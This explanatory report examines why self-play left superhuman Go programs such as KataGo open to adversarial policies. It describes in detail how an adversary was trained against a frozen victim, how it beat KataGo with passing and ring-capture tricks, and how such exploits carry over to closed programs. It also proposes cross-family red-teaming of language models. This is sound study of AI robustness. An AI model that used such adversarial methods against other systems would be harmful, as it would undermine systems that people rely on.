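# Using outside systems to find flaws that self-play misses: evidence from game-playing AI and what it says about red-teaming across model families

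## What is self-play, and why was it expected to remove a player's weaknesses?

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against current or past copies of itself. It needs no human teachers or records of human games, and since 2017 it has produced programs that play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go far above human level, including KataGo, an openly available Go program. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and human amateurs can beat that opponent. This is puzzling because in every self-play game the program faces an opponent of its own strength that is playing to win, which looks like a way to find weaknesses.

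### How the training works

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, an algorithm that combines a neural network with a tree search. KataGo's training is modelled on AlphaZero.

The network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, used as a first guess at what to play. The other is a number v between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win), which estimates how the game will end. The network starts from random weights, so at first neither output is informative.

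The search then improves on the guess. It looks ahead from the current position by building a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, give the rule that decides where the tree grows. At each position s, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

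Here Q(s,a) is the average of the network's estimates for the positions already examined beyond that move, P(s,a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s) is the number of times the search has passed through the position, N(s,a) is the number of times it has tried the move there, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the estimate to update the average for every move that led there. The number of positions examined before each move is called the number of visits, and more visits make play stronger.

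The search therefore depends heavily on the network's first guess. Suppose that c = 1 and the favoured move has an average value of 0.5. An untried move starts with Q = 0. If the network gives it a probability of one in a thousand, its score is 0.001 · √N(s), and the search will not try it until after about 250,000 visits, so a search of a few thousand visits would miss the move even if it won immediately. Most of the time this selectivity is a strength. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for the champion program Stockfish, and lost none of the 100 games in their match.

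Once a training game is over, the program adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + λ‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result (+1, 0 or −1). The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities p towards π, the shares of the visits that the search gave to each move. The third keeps the weights small. The updated network then plays the next games. Since network and search together play better than the network alone, there is always a somewhat better player to imitate, and DeepMind (2017), the company behind these programs, described an earlier version as becoming "its own teacher".

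### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. A strategy is a rule for choosing a move in every position, possibly with some randomness. A best response to a strategy is one that scores highest against it on average. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the first player the same expected result, called the value of the game and written v*. An equilibrium strategy guarantees the first player at least v* on average against any opponent, and the second player at least −v*.

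Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. In the formulation of Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, the shortfall of a strategy π is

δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

where b(π) is the best response to π and v(π, b(π)) is what π scores against it. Rock-paper-scissors makes this concrete. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1; the value of the game is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper, so the exploitability is 1. A player who chooses rock half of the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each is harder to punish: constant paper wins half of the rounds and loses a quarter, for an exploitability of 0.25. Choosing each with probability one third brings it down to 0.

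Nobody can calculate a Go program's exploitability exactly, because finding a best response requires a pass through the whole game tree, and Go has roughly 10^170 decision points. Researchers can only find a lower bound by freezing the program, training an opponent against it, and recording how often the opponent wins. Frequent wins show that the program is exploitable, but a lack of wins doesn't show that it is unexploitable, because a better opponent might have won. Timbers and colleagues also point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to learn the exploit.

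### Why self-play looked like a cure

If a program has a bad habit that loses to a particular reply, the copy it plays against will eventually find that reply and win. Training then makes the reply more common, so the habit loses more games and training makes it rarer. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, described self-play this way to Reddit users in 2017, saying that each iteration tries to find the "anti-strategy" to the version before it. He added that optimal play was out of reach and that some weaknesses would always remain.

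Silver had evidence for the argument. AlphaGo's developers had collected 100 of what they called its delusions, positions that it persistently misjudged. In *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, Silver said that the fully trained AlphaZero judged all 100 correctly without any special training on them. He described reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind self-play, as "recognizing the holes in your own knowledge". The result is encouraging, but the test covered only weaknesses that the developers already knew about. Doggers's *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength* reports a podcast in which Silver predicted that AlphaZero with more computing power would one day beat the existing version 100–0, then lose to a later version by the same score, and so on for the rest of his life. On this view, every version still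 has weaknesses, and the way to remove them is more of the same training.

The tree search seemed to provide further protection. Thomas Anthony, who had worked on a very similar algorithm, argued in the same Reddit discussion that an opponent cannot easily force such a program into unfamiliar positions. The opponent would usually have to play some moves that the search has already found strong replies to, and would be hopelessly behind by the time it reached those positions.

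Game theory gave a more formal reason for confidence in self-play. In fictitious play, a procedure Brown published in 1951, two players play a game repeatedly, each choosing the best response to the average of the other's past play. Julia Robinson proved the same year that in two-player zero-sum games these averages converge to equilibrium. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) describes a Nash equilibrium as a fixed point of self-play, the only kind of point at which rational players who learn against each other can stop changing their strategies. If a self-play program converged in this way, its exploitability would shrink towards zero.

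AlphaZero follows fictitious play only loosely. It plays against its latest network, while a fictitious player responds to the average of all past play. Its search improves on the network's own moves but falls far short of a best response. Its finished product is the last network, but Robinson's theorem is about the average. Even ideal fictitious play can be extremely slow. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) measure distance from equilibrium by the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, this sum falls in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. They construct a game with 20 actions per player in which the same reduction takes 10,000 times as many rounds, and one with 76 actions in which it takes 100 million times as many. These games are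 contrived, and nobody knows the corresponding rate for Go. But a method that converges in the limit can still leave a player highly exploitable at the end of any affordable training run.

The guarantee also depends on the game being zero-sum. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum version of rock-paper-scissors in 1964 in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium.

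### Cycles

Plain self-play, without the averaging, fails even in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. If the first program always plays rock, its successor learns to always play paper, the next version always plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. Each new version wins every game against the one before it, but three rounds of training have led back to the start, and the exploitability was 1 throughout.

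In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues trace this failure to the hidden assumption that a program that beats its predecessor also beats everything its predecessor could beat. The assumption holds in transitive games, where the difference between two players' ratings determines the outcome. It fails when players form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They prove that every game in the class they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, so how well the assumption holds depends on the relative sizes of the two parts.

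In an invented example, programs A, B and C have ratings of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. A cyclic part adds 1 to B's margin against A, to C's against B, and to A's against C. B then beats A by 1.3 and C beats B by 1.3, but A beats C by 0.4 despite having the lowest rating. If the cyclic part is only 0.2, C beats A by 0.4, and each program beats those rated below it.

Balduzzi and colleagues warn that someone who has seen only rock and paper will conclude that paper is the better strategy, since nothing in their games contradicts this until scissors appears. A developer who tests each new version of a program against the older ones faces the same problem, because ratings would climb steadily both in a transitive game and in a cycle with one piece missing. In Balduzzi and colleagues' experiments on two resource-allocation games with strong cycles, self-play came last among four training methods.

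Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that strong play in Go is mostly free of cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, with skill as its height and the number of cycles as its width. The top is enormously wide at middling skill, then narrows towards a point as players become stronger and styles that counter one another matter less. They prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies by having each player first fill half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. A prearranged table then decides which player deliberately loses. No sensible player would use these strategies. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same shape in human games from Lichess, with cycles most common at middle ratings and rarer above them.

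If this is right, self-play might cycle among strategies early in training, but a program as strong as KataGo should be past that stage. KataGo's defeat does not fit this prediction. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the opponent that Wang and colleagues trained, but that opponent beats KataGo.

The evidence for the spinning top does not rule out such a loop. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players per game from standard search programs, varying the search depth and random seed and including some players that tried to lose. For Go, they used a three-by-three board. None of these players had trained against one particular opponent. The paper's theorem about skill levels is also weaker than the picture suggests, because it ranks groups of strategies rather than single strategies. A stronger group, mixed in the right proportions, does at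 least as well as a weaker one, but a single member of it may still lose to a strategy from a much weaker group, and a trained program is a single member. Czarnecki and colleagues caution that cycles may hurt learning algorithms more than they hurt people, and they mention the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. The spinning top may well describe how players do against typical opponents, but it gives little assurance about how they would do against an opponent built to beat them.

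### Positions that neither copy chooses to reach

Besides cycles, self-play has another problem, which is that a program learns only from positions that both sides' moves lead to in its own games. AlphaZero trained on hundreds of millions of Go positions, a tiny fraction of those that exist, and its network has to generalise to the rest. Trudeau and Bowling describe how little the algorithm does to broaden this sample. Every game starts from the opening position. The program adds noise to the network's move probabilities only for the current position on the board, not for positions deeper in the search tree. It samples its moves at random only near the start of the game, and after that it plays the move the search visited most.

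An error shared by both copies of the network can survive self-play indefinitely. If the network rates a doomed group of stones as safe, it does so for both colours. The copy that owns the group doesn't defend it, the other copy doesn't attack it, and the game ends without a result that contradicts the estimate. The argument for self-play assumed that the opposing copy would punish the weakness. To do that, it would have to find the punishment by chance, often enough to affect training, in a position that seldom arises. Wang and colleagues conclude that self-play has probably removed the exploits that are easy to discover, leaving those that a copy is unlikely to find.

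An experiment on a smaller board suggests that such leftover weaknesses are common. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a program for 9×9 Go that had almost stopped improving and trained it further in three ways. Neither ordinary self-play from the empty board nor self-play from randomly chosen earlier positions made it stronger. In the third version, they started many games from positions where the program's evaluation had differed most from the eventual result, and its win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2%. The program had been misjudging positions it could reach, and ordinary self-play was no longer correcting those errors. This was a gain in general strength, though, and is not direct evidence about resistance to an opponent that hunts for flaws. KataGo already starts some of its training games from randomised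 or altered positions, as Tsai and colleagues note, but it was still vulnerable to such an opponent.

### Three ways to be an outsider

If copies share their errors, one remedy is to bring in an opponent that is not a copy. For language models, this has become a practical proposal to have a model from a different family do the red-teaming, which is the deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system fails, so that the failures can be repaired. A model family is the set of models that one developer builds on a common base or design, such as the GPT or the Claude models. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), for example, counts a Llama model as "cross-family" when it judges the answers of a Qwen model. The hope is that the outside model will find blind spots, meaning classes of situations that a system misjudges and that its own training and testing do not reveal.

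Because family names can mislead, this report also uses the terms "lineage" and "training recipe". A lineage is a set of models linked by descent, through shared weights, successive versions or training on one another's output. It can include models from different companies, as when one developer trains a model on text that another developer's model wrote. A training recipe is the algorithm, data sources and objective used to make a system. Two systems can share a recipe without sharing any weights.

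A tester can be an outsider by strength, by objective or by ancestry. A version of KataGo trained for another year would be an outsider to today's KataGo by strength alone, and Wang and colleagues don't count a win by that version as an attack. Their own program was an outsider by objective. It was an adversary, a program trained only to beat one particular opponent, called the victim. It was a weaker player overall than the victim.

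It is harder to say whether the adversary's origins make it an outsider. It started from random weights, so it inherited nothing directly from KataGo, but it used KataGo's network design and most of its training method. During training, it could also use the victim's network to predict the victim's moves. New weights alone may not make a system an outsider. In the interview about AlphaZero's delusions, Silver mentioned that when his team reran the algorithm from new random weights, it corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order. This was a remark in conversation, not a published measurement, but it suggests that a system's mistakes depend on its design and training method as well as its particular weights. A tester from another company that was built and trained in much the same way might therefore be less of an outsider than its name implies.

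Red-teaming across model families usually changes two things at once. A Claude model told to break a GPT model comes from a different family and also has a different objective, since the GPT model's ordinary task is to be useful. If the Claude model finds failures that OpenAI's routine tests missed, either difference could be the reason. To separate the two, researchers would have to give a second GPT model the same instructions and budget, then compare what the two testers find.

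## How did a program that loses to amateurs beat the best Go program?

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. In a game where every opponent is trying to win, a strong player ought to be hard to trick. They found two ways to beat it. In one, KataGo ends the game too early, which a simple extra rule prevents. In the other, KataGo loses a large ring-shaped group of stones that it could easily have saved, and this happens even when it examines ten million positions before each move.

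### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move once placed. The empty points next to a stone along the grid lines are its liberties. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties, and a player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

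A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it as long as its owner answers correctly. Most living groups contain two separate holes, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but a stone placed in either eye would have no liberties while the other stays open. A group that its owner cannot save is dead, even if its stones are still on the board.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point in regions bordered only by their stones. White gets 6.5 extra points in these games because Black moves first. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs can't make that agreement, so the Tromp-Taylor rules used in computer Go score the final board almost exactly as it stands.

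### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

The project began with a board position that one team member made by hand. In positions of this kind, Black can win by following a simple rule about which stones to connect, yet KataGo loses 40% of the time when it plays Black against a copy of itself. Such a position reveals a blind spot, but a real opponent might never be able to reach it. Wang and colleagues wanted a player that could reach such positions from an empty board while KataGo was trying to win.

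The researchers could give KataGo's network any position and read off the move probabilities and the estimated result, but they did not use its weights, although these are public. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access. KataGo stayed fixed throughout the attack, so its losses did not change how it played.

The adversary trained through a method called victim-play instead of self-play. It played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and its network learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

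The researchers also had to change the tree search. AlphaZero's search uses one network to choose moves for both sides, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy. Against a different opponent, it would plan for replies that the opponent is unlikely to make. In the modified search, the adversary's network still guides the adversary's moves, but on KataGo's turns the search samples a move from the probabilities given by KataGo's network. Suppose a trap works unless the opponent finds one particular reply. Once an ordinary search finds that reply, it rejects the trap because it treats the reply as the move the opponent will play. If KataGo's network gives the reply a probability of 2%, the modified search gives the trap a 98% chance of working.

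This model of KataGo is accurate only when KataGo plays without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's whole search at each of its simulated turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo gets. Wang and colleagues trained with the version without search, so the adversary consistently underestimated any KataGo that searched.

The adversary's network started from random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have broken the limits on access, and starting fresh also made it more likely that training would find weaknesses in KataGo instead of producing another strong Go player. The network was also small, using about 1/48 as much computation as KataGo's to evaluate a position.

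A player that starts out playing at random loses almost every game to KataGo, so it learns little from the results about which moves were better. Wang and colleagues addressed this in two ways. First, they used KataGo's training method, which also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point at the end, so it can learn something about Go even from a lost game. Second, they used a curriculum, a series of gradually harder opponents. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, and the adversary began against an early, weak one and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half of its games. In the longer of their two main training runs, it then faced the strongest network with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

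### Winning by passing

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. In that mode KataGo follows its network's first guess but still plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary's strategy looks absurd to a Go player. It secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and scatters a few weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo could capture most of these stones but passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under the computer rules, an empty region that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player. Because of the scattered stones, KataGo gets no points for the empty space in its area, while the adversary scores its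 whole corner.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it didn't pass. After its final move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by about 135 points when KataGo was one pass away from losing by an average of 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results of the same games almost perfectly, so a network of this type can learn to judge such positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network had not learned to do so because the positions were very different from those in its self-play games. An earlier KataGo network, about a quarter of the way through training, was even more vulnerable. Without search, it lost every game to a program that made random moves and passed whenever passing would win.

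Many Go players were unimpressed. In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, several pointed out that any human would have declared the scattered stones dead and KataGo the winner. Some also argued that KataGo had played correctly under the rules it trained on and lost only because the researchers scored the games under different ones.

That further claim was wrong. KataGo trains under many variants of the rules, and its network receives the current variant as part of its input. The variant used in these games was at least as common in its training as any other. That variant automatically removes some dead stones, but only where the stones around them would survive even if their owner passed for the rest of the game, and KataGo's stones did not meet that condition. KataGo also has settings that make it pass earlier, as a courtesy to human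 opponents, but Wang and colleagues had switched them off. One commenter who had made the argument about different rules withdrew it after checking the definitions. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, add that KataGo has no built-in representation of how people play, so its safety from this exploit under human rules is largely luck. They concede that human players might have found the flaw years earlier if they could have won with it.

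A better objection was that a little search stops the exploit. Once KataGo examines what happens if both players pass, it finds that it would lose, so it plays on. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, in its first version, reported a win rate above 50% even against a KataGo with nearly superhuman search. But according to the LessWrong discussion, David Wu, KataGo's creator, could reproduce the early passing only when he switched off the search. Wang and colleagues later repeated their tests with settings closer to those of real matches. At 8 visits per move, the adversary won 15% of its games with the low-compute model of KataGo and 88% with the faithful one. At 32 visits, it could no longer exploit KataGo.

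People almost never run KataGo with so little search. One commenter argued that the network's first guess doesn't need to be right about every position, because the search is meant to correct it. This is a convincing defence of KataGo against the passing exploit, but it would fail against an exploit that also worked against a deep search.

### A patch, and a second attack

Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a fixed rule against the exploit. It could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own permanently safe territory. The first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. The patched version was only slightly weaker than the original, winning about 46% of its games against it.

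The patch created a new weakness. Go has standoffs, known as seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave the area alone. A program that isn't allowed to pass may have to make the losing move. The team discovered this by training another adversary, starting from the weights of an early KataGo network. It learned to set up such standoffs and beat the patched KataGo, but it lost to the original. The adversary that started from random weights found a flaw in the original KataGo. One training run of each kind can't show whether the different starting points caused this difference.

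The adversary learned to exploit KataGo's flaw gradually. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, reviewed games from different stages of the adversary's training. After about 220 million training steps, it was winning by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, but it almost never beat KataGo with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, it mostly attacked ring-shaped groups. It didn't win consistently against deeper search until near 500 million steps, when its traps took more moves to close.

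The finished adversary used 600 visits per move, and its results were as follows.

| KataGo's search per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Original | 50 | 72% |

The wins against the original KataGo rule out the possibility that the adversary was exploiting some oddity of the patch. The win rate at ten million visits is imprecise because it comes from only 50 games, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable against a search that takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

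Without search, KataGo was only about as good as a professional, but it was certainly superhuman in the matches where it used search. Wang and colleagues estimate that with just 512 visits it would have a rating of about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human player. With a gap that large, the stronger side should win about 98% of games. The estimate links KataGo to human players through a chain of other programs, and it assumes that a player who does better against one opponent will also do better against the next. The adversary violates that assumption, but it seems reasonable for opponents not trained to exploit KataGo.

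Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. Each game took more computation near the end of the curriculum, when KataGo was searching deeply before every move. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Both percentages of computation may be overestimates, because the figure for KataGo's training is a lower bound.

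### How the ring forms

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, includes Pelrine's commentary on a typical game. KataGo played Black, with the patch and 1,600 visits per move, against an earlier version of the adversary.

The adversary played poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo's network gave KataGo a more than 90% chance of winning. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, the adversary played mostly near the edges, which left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helped the adversary later, because a program already strong in an area can safely ignore several moves there.

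At move 74, the adversary started to use its "dead" stones. Over more than 100 moves, it led KataGo into surrounding them with a closed ring of stones. Meanwhile, the adversary was building a wall around the ring. With enemy stones both inside and outside it, the ring was slowly running out of room.

KataGo could still have saved the ring just before move 189, and it would then have won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 it could no longer save the ring. The game lasted another 109 moves, and KataGo lost by 83.5 points.

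In most games of this kind, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move. Sometimes it swings wildly instead. In another game on the website, the estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. It fell sharply and recovered once more before the adversary captured the ring at move 273.

Wu has suggested a cause for these misjudgements. To count a large group's liberties, the network has to combine information from distant parts of the board, which it passes from point to point through its layers. In a ring, this information can travel all the way round to where it started. If the network cannot detect this, it may count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the ring as very safe, however few it has. This hypothesis fits the fact that the errors concern rings in particular.

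Search does not reliably correct the error, because it relies on estimates from the same network. Until the search reaches the capture, the network tends to misjudge the positions along the way too. The adversary appears to have learned to exploit this. Pelrine compared 25 wins by the earlier adversary against a shallow search with 25 wins by the finished version against a search of ten million visits. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win in the games against the shallow search, and 8.4 moves after it in the games against the deep one.

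More search helps to some extent. Pelrine picked ten positions from lost games in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the team also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, and KataGo chose a losing move in all five, even after examining a billion positions for each.

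Wang and colleagues also looked for traces of the error inside the network. They prepared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The score, the fate of each group and the best next moves were virtually the same in both, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently.

They then compared the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Layer 26 of roughly 40 has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. When the ring was broken, two or three of these channels changed across the whole board. Earlier layers showed no comparable change. As a check, the team moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels no longer stood out. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a version that had since trained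 on ring positions.

This is good evidence that these channels respond to rings. It doesn't establish that the error begins there, since the retrained network starts to differ from the original several layers earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on the channels as a next step. Until someone does so, we can't tell whether the channels cause the misjudgement or only result from it.

### Why the adversary is not simply a better player

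The adversary that beat KataGo at ten million visits is bad at Go. *Human games*, another page of the project's website, shows Tony Wang, a researcher on the project and a Go novice, beating it in two games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also beat the passing adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time. The ring-capturing adversary played the public on an online Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

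The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. If the adversary beat KataGo by playing better Go, it would beat amateurs too, so its wins must come from a weakness in KataGo that amateurs do not share.

The games against humans have one weakness as evidence, which is that the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so it planned for KataGo's moves rather than a human's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have let the adversary win, but they didn't test this.

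Other results support the same conclusion without involving humans. As the adversary trained, it began to win less often against a much weaker network from early in KataGo's training. Pelrine attributes this to the weak network's many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the group under attack. A player improving at Go in general would have had no trouble with that opponent. Although the adversary trained on boards from 7×7 upwards, it beat KataGo with search only on boards of at least 12×12, which are also the ones on which it builds rings.

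The complaint about scoring rules does not apply to the ring attack, because the adversary captures a large part of KataGo's stones and wins under both human and computer rules. Pelrine later learned the method from the adversary's games and used it to beat KataGo himself. One commenter on *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* wrote again after the new version appeared, saying that it dealt with the worry about a technicality.

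Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either flaw before. These users were outsiders in the sense that humans are not descended from KataGo and don't share its network design, but presumably few of them were searching systematically for a way to make it lose. The adversary played about a million games for that purpose alone, and it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the goal and this inside knowledge, but the knowledge clearly helped. In a test with an earlier version of the adversary, a faithful model of KataGo's search led to more wins than a model that took less compute.

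The adversary may itself have had a mild form of the flaw it exploited. Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let KataGo save the ring, mainly, it seems, because its search predicted that KataGo would not defend. Wang and colleagues think the adversary's own network, which has the same basic design as KataGo's, may also misjudge rings somewhat. If so, the adversary still found the weakness because its training depended on who actually won each game, which the rules of Go determine regardless of what either network predicts.

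## Did other Go programs share the flaw, and could training remove it?

KataGo is one of several Go programs that different teams built on AlphaZero's method. Nearly every program that people have tested has the same trouble with rings, including one with a different kind of neural network, which suggests that the flaw didn't come from some accident of KataGo's training. Two kinds of retraining made KataGo harder to beat, but neither removed the weakness.

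### The attack on other programs

Wang and colleagues took the adversary they had trained to beat KataGo and played it, without retraining, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, and those predictions were often wrong.

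The adversary plays like a novice and loses to amateurs, so it should win almost no games against a superhuman program. In the Elo system, which converts win rates into rating gaps, a player rated 2,000 points below its opponent would win about one game in 100,000. The adversary's win rates of 6.1% and 3.5% correspond to gaps of only about 475 and 575 points. It could win that often only if these programs share some of KataGo's weakness.

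Wu tested other programs more directly by giving positions containing rings to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent reproduction of AlphaZero. All three badly misjudged the positions. He thinks the adversary rarely beat other programs mainly because it had never trained against them. Differences in playing style may also make a ring easier or harder to set up against a particular program. So if an attack trained against one program rarely beats another, that is weak evidence that the second program lacks the flaw.

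People were better than the adversary at transferring the attack between programs. Pelrine won more than 90% of his games on a public server against a top-ranked KataGo bot that Wang's team did not run. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each examined 100,000 positions per move. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

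FineArt belongs to the Chinese company Tencent, which has not published the program's code. An attacker can't inspect its network or train against it for a million games, but they only need the idea of the ring, which they can learn from games against an open program. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop an exploit on an open system and then use it against a closed one.

Go programs had shared other weaknesses before rings. In the discussion where Wu reported his tests, a member of the attack team mentioned two, the ladder (a simple chase that can run across the whole board) and the Flying Dagger (a complicated opening sequence). Both weaknesses were widespread among Go programs until developers built specific countermeasures.

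### Why separate programs might make the same mistake

Wu suggests that the network's design and training data lead it to count a ring's liberties more than once. Both factors would apply to other programs modelled on AlphaZero.

The claim about design concerns convolutional networks, which all these programs used. Each layer passes information only between neighbouring points, although KataGo also has some components that summarise the whole board. Wu describes a natural way for this kind of network to count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. If a stone receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes a count of four to its western neighbour. This method works for any group that branches like a tree, but not for a ring.

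Wu argued that programs are almost never punished for this mistake in self-play, and estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. The simple counting rule is right in all the other games, so training does little to replace it with a more complicated one. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are no problem, because they appear constantly and a few layers can cover the whole shape. Wu was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right.

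Like Wang and colleagues, he found that breaking the ring removed the misjudgement, even when the group inside was still surrounded. That doesn't show whether the closed loop causes the error because of convolution, rarity, or both.

If convolution causes the flaw, a network that can relate distant points directly should judge rings correctly. If the flaw arises because rings are rare in the training games, adding more of them should fix it. Researchers have now tried both approaches.

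### A program without convolutions

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a type of network in which each layer can combine information from any part of the board. Their method was otherwise similar to KataGo's. The program started from random weights and learned only from its own games, which makes it a cleaner test than earlier transformer Go programs. Those had learned from games by humans and convolutional programs and might have picked up their mistakes.

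Training the program took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 graphics processor. With 65,536 visits per move, it was about as strong as the best human players. It reached ninth place on a public Go server and won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary had not played the transformer before, yet it won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, still by capturing rings. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand with a ring attack, and found this the easiest of all the attacks he tried to reproduce.

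The team constructed a position on an 11×11 board that isolates the error. Black is winning, but with 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was correct. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the original position correctly.

For comparison, the team trained a small convolutional program with the same settings. It was also highly vulnerable to the same adversary, so the weakness was not specific to transformers. In both programs, the weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of fading as they became stronger. The transformer was a somewhat better player by the time it became vulnerable, so its design may have helped a little.

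Alternating convolutional and transformer layers may help more. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a network with this design lowered the success rate of a ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But according to Tseng and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version of the work, the test used positions from Wang and colleagues' attack, so an adversary trained against the new network might do better.

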